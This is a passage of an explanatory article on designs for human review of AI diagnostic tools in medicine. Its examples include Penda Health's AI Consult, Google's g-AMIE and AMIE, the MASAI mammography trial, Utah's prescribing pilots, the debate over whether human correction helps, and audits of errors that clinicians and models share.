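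In Amoei's example of 1,000 cases, the second clinician would review the 140 in which only one party is wrong. If they decided 80% of those correctly (my assumption), 43 errors would remain, including the 15 shared ones, compared with 75 for the model alone. Eighty percent may be optimistic, since disagreements tend to occur in hard cases.

The design also fails without warning if the two opinions aren't independent. If the model copies the clinician's wrong diagnosis, there is no disagreement to prompt a review.

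### Unstable answers and dangerous symptoms

Amoei and colleagues propose that humans review cases with specific warning signs, instead of a fixed share of all cases. Some signs concern the model's answer, such as an invented fact, an unsupported citation, agreement with an unsafe premise, or a different answer when the same case is run again. Others concern the patient, such as a rare, atypical or urgent presentation.

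The Polish primary-care cases give an idea of how many errors an instability trigger would catch. Doctorina answered all 150 cases twice, and in 22 of them its first-listed diagnosis was right in one run and wrong in the other. Reviewing those 22 would have caught ten of the 27 errors in the first run. The reviewers would also have checked 12 correct diagnoses and missed the 17 cases that Doctorina got wrong both times. Running a case twice takes little compute, so this is a reasonable filter, but it can't detect an error that the model makes every time.

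A trigger based on symptoms doesn't depend on anyone's diagnosis, so it can catch shared errors. If the hospital had sent every breathless patient who had recently been immobile to a second clinician, patient E might have been among them. But lists of trigger symptoms favour diseases that already look dangerous. They would seldom include the back pain of an early spinal abscess, and a rare disease can't trigger a review until somebody suspects it.

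Reviewing a random sample of agreed cases avoids that bias but finds few errors. In Amoei's example, the clinician and the model are both right in 845 cases and both wrong in 15, so a random sample of 100 of these cases would contain about two shared errors. Reviewing the sample may help a hospital estimate how common shared errors are, but it will protect very few patients.

### A model that interrupts only for likely errors

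Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has a language model review clinicians' work. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes Penda's tool, AI Consult, which sends the notes to GPT-4o whenever the clinician finishes a section such as the history or diagnosis. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell marks a moderate concern that the clinician can choose to read, and a red pop-up marks a serious concern that they must acknowledge before continuing.

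An earlier version gave feedback only on request, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Automatic alerts didn't depend on clinicians asking for feedback, but they could easily become a nuisance. In testing, gaps in the patient's history set off too many red alerts, so Penda relaxed the threshold for those gaps but kept red alerts for missing vital signs.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit in which the tool worked as intended. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. His record already showed a high heart rate, but nobody had given it enough weight until a yellow alert flagged it and prompted her to check his heart. She heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

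In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Physicians who didn't know about the study then rated the notes from a sample of visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%), or about one fewer in every 18 visits. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

At first, clinicians who could see the software's red alerts left them unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same share as colleagues who couldn't see them. Their rate fell to 20% only after Penda made the tool more reliable, coached its clinicians and showed them how they ranked against their peers.

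The ratings also show what the tool missed. The table groups visits by the last signal the model gave for each part of the visit, and gives the share with an error in that part. Clinicians without the tool never saw the signals for their visits.

| Last signal | Diagnostic errors | Errors in choosing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 30.7% |

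For diagnosis, the colours separated riskier visits from safer ones, but a fifth of the visits with a green tick still contained an error. For tests, the colours did not distinguish risky visits from safe ones, which is worrying because malpractice claims often involve tests that were never ordered. The exact rates are uncertain because physicians often disagreed about which diagnoses were wrong. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement was only 0.23, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

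### Whether Penda's patients did better

A later randomized trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured patients' health outcomes. It assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failure meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care elsewhere, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, all within 14 days. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinical officers had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinical officers did not.

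After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public reports this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is misleading because the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures. One of them, Bilal Mateen, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

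Among 2,000 notes that physicians reviewed, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool as without it. Some of this improvement could be better wording, because clinicians were able to copy the model's suggestions into the record.

The physicians also examined 1,000 red alerts. They considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the physicians thought 72% of these responses were unjustified.

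Clinicians also failed to catch much of the bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) evaluated 1,469 records from 2024, when Penda still used the earlier version, and found actively harmful recommendations in 115. In 67 of those, the harmful advice appeared in the final notes. Clinicians kept it out of the other 48, so removing them from the process would have made matters worse, at least with that model. In 118 visits, the final notes no longer contained a risk that was in the clinician's first version.

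### A model that leaves the diagnosis to a physician

Google has tested the reverse arrangement with AMIE, its conversational system for diagnosis. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called g-AMIE, which interviews the patient but may not offer them a diagnosis or treatment. A second program checks each message for medical advice before the patient sees it. G-AMIE then writes up the case for a supervising physician, with a proposed diagnosis and a draft message to the patient. The physician can edit everything and decides whether to send the message or arrange a follow-up consultation.

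A physician still reviews every patient, but supervising each consultation took about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. This works only if the physician can spot a mistake from the transcript and the write-up, which they can't do if g-AMIE never asked the right question. In 60 consultations with actors, g-AMIE covered only 64% of the warning symptoms that the case writers had listed. Under the same rules, which were unfamiliar to them, early-career physicians covered 40% and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants covered 52%.

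The physicians' edits to g-AMIE's drafts improved the differential diagnosis in about four of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. Both the physicians and the independent raters may have judged unusually long notes by what they were used to, and many edits only shortened the text. The edits also helped in ways this comparison doesn't measure, because the physicians consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had invented or got wrong and often added advice to seek more urgent care.

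AI has so far been supervised more closely when interviewing real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), AMIE interviewed 100 patients before urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. A physician watched every chat live, ready to stop it if the patient seemed distressed or at risk. No chat needed stopping, but supervisors added a clarification or correction for three patients. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of the 98 cases analysed, and the final diagnosis was ranked first in 56%.

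None of the 100 chats was stopped, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. The clinic had already excluded emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints. The study supports trying the system with lighter supervision in similar patients, but it doesn't show which chats a physician could safely leave unwatched.

### Review that depends on a score or shrinks over time

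The largest test of selective review again involves image reading, not language models. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, a program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram.

The trial's interim report in *The Lancet Oncology* (2023) found that the scoring system cut the number of readings by 44% and detected more cancers, 6.1 per 1,000 women compared with 5.1. Any cancers missed among the images with low scores would tend to appear as interval cancers, which patients or their doctors discover between screenings. The final results, published in 2026, showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the system and 1.76 without it, so there was no sign that removing the second reader did harm. This is strong evidence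 for the design in mammography, where every case has the same kind of image and the question is always whether there is cancer.

Utah's acne pilot reduces review over time. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes an app from the company Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments for adults, using facial images and structured clinical data. It can choose only from preapproved creams and other topical treatments, and it doesn't cover severe acne. The pilot runs until October 2027, in three stages:

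- for 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it
- for 500 patients, the app prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily
- after that, a physician reviews a weekly sample

This design depends on the early patients resembling the later ones and on errors being common enough to show up among them. If the app made a serious mistake in one patient in 100, the chance of seeing none in the first stage would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If it made one in 1,000, the chance of seeing none in the first two stages would be 55%. The narrow choice of drugs therefore probably protects patients more than the review does.

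Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the app's recommendations in real cases. If the app and a clinician made the same error, it would count as agreement. The rate may also be higher if the clinicians saw the recommendation before forming a view.

Utah used the same approach earlier for renewing prescriptions. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. That is more than twice as many as in the acne pilot, even though a renewal doesn't require a new diagnosis. But the renewal pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, some of which can do far more harm than an acne cream. Utah's medical board worried that the system would authorize refills without the necessary oversight. The state responded in *Medical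 Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that physicians review every renewal in the first phase, but that doesn't address oversight in later phases.

The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asked whether the acne app needs clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a medical device. The state's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm from the app's outputs and states that the waiver is not an endorsement.

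### The argument that human correction makes things worse

All these designs assume that a human reviewer improves the cases they see. Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla dispute this in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in *JAMA*. They argue that models already match or beat physicians at taking histories, listing diagnoses, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. They also argue that once a model is consistently better than people working alone, people who correct it will probably add more errors than they remove. They expect autonomous systems to be ready for some medical work, perhaps much of it, by 2030.

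Two of the four have a financial interest in the answer. Medical Economics reports that Vinod Khosla has investments in OpenAI and in the AI company Curai Health, and that Neal Khosla is Curai's chief executive.

Their main evidence is the review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues. People and AI working together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but adding a person lowered performance when the AI was better. The essay gives two reasons for the lower performance. People, especially experts, tend to distrust a computer's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. Physicians may also lose skill as they rely on AI. Emanuel and his co-authors draw a parallel with chess, where computers alone had surpassed the best teams of people and computers by 2017.

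The logic is easier to assess as a formula. Let *m* be the model's error rate, *r* the share of its errors that a reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of its correct answers that the reviewer spoils. Review reduces errors only if

*r* × *m* > *w* × (1 − *m*).

If the model is wrong in 7.5% of cases and the reviewer corrects half of its errors, review reduces the total number of errors only if the reviewer changes fewer than about 4% of the correct answers to wrong ones. If the model's error rate falls to 2%, that limit falls to about 1%. Emanuel and his co-authors are therefore right that a reviewer who once helped can become harmful without getting any worse. The physicians who edited g-AMIE's differentials made three times as many worse as better, so their review may already do more harm than good.

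The argument is strong against having a physician revise every answer, but much weaker against sending them only the cases where the model is most likely to be wrong. By the formula, if a trigger selects cases in which the model is wrong 30% of the time, the same reviewer can change up to 21% of the correct answers to wrong ones and still help.

Critics have mostly questioned the evidence. BMJ Digital Health & AI's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that models alone can beat people using the same models on complex reasoning tasks, but objects that the studies showing this don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice. Emanuel and his co-authors concede that most of their evidence comes from simulations, and that physicians did as well or better in some recent studies, including on cases with atypical features.

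John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that he doubted anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. Many patients would share his reluctance, but it doesn't show whether doctors or language models are more accurate.

Human review also raises the problem of who is responsible for errors. BMJ (2026) notes that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), the physician Robert Wachter recalls the legal scholar Michelle Mello asking whether it is fair to make a physician review a system that was right the last 20 times, when patients will sue the physician if it fails. Review does little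 for safety if a hospital keeps the reviewer mainly to have someone to blame.

### Measuring the overlap before adoption

To choose among these designs, a hospital needs to know how often its clinicians and the model both get the same case wrong. Amoei and colleagues propose an audit before adoption. Clinicians record a diagnosis and plan without help, a fixed version of the model answers from the same information, and reviewers score both against a reference diagnosis. The hospital then counts the cases in which both were right, only the clinician was right, only the model was right, or neither was. It repeats the audit with clinicians using the model, because the first round can't show whether they would accept its corrections or copy its mistakes.

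The hospital sets its limits in advance. Amoei and colleagues suggest, for example, rejecting a model if the double-fault rate is more than 1.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent, with a stricter limit for cases of serious harm. If the confidence interval includes the limit, the hospital has to review more cases or restrict how it uses the model.

That test requires a very large number of cases. At the error rates in the example, a pair whose errors are independent would pass only 3% of 1,000-case audits and 60% of 20,000-case audits. In 1,000 cases, such a pair would share about seven errors on average, and the limit is between eight and nine. The whole confidence interval falls below that limit only if the audit finds two shared errors or fewer. In 20,000 cases, the expected number is about 142, and the pair passes with up to 145.

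Reviewing 20,000 cases at ten minutes each would take more than 3,300 hours. Even if the hospital relaxed the limit to twice the expected rate, an independent pair would pass only about 43% of 1,000-case audits, by the same calculation.

Independence may be the wrong standard, because some cases are hard for everyone, and most models and clinicians will therefore miss the same cases more often than independence predicts. The best of Zöller's models had a ratio of 1.4 with individual physicians and would fail this standard, although it caught about half of the diagnoses they missed. A hospital could set a minimum share of clinicians' errors that the model must get right. An audit of 1,000 cases would estimate that share fairly well. For the 84% in Amoei's example, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 76% to 90%. Measuring serious harm would still require a larger audit, because an outcome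 that affects 1% of patients would occur only about ten times in 1,000 cases.

### Checking again after each update

An audit covers one version of a model used by one group of clinicians, so Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to repeat it after any material update or safety signal. They also want hospitals to recalculate the four counts regularly from samples of ordinary cases. Reviewers would look for a rising double-fault rate or a fall in the share of clinicians' errors that the model catches, and named staff could pause the tool. Amoei and colleagues admit that repeated audits will be hardest where vendors update their models often, as most of the market now does.

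A hospital could collect the data more easily by adapting a method used with Penda's software, AI Consult. For clinicians without access, the software ran in a "shadow mode" that recorded its alerts without showing them. A hospital could run each new version this way for a few weeks before switching over, collecting the model's answers on current patients and clinicians' diagnoses that the new version had not influenced. Reviewers would still have to establish the correct diagnosis for a sample that includes cases where the clinician and the model agreed.

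Shadow mode works less well once clinicians use an older version of the model, because their diagnoses are no longer unaided. The hospital would need some clinicians to keep recording an opinion before they see the model's. Amoei and colleagues ask for this in every case, which also preserves the disagreements a hospital can use to decide when to call a second clinician.
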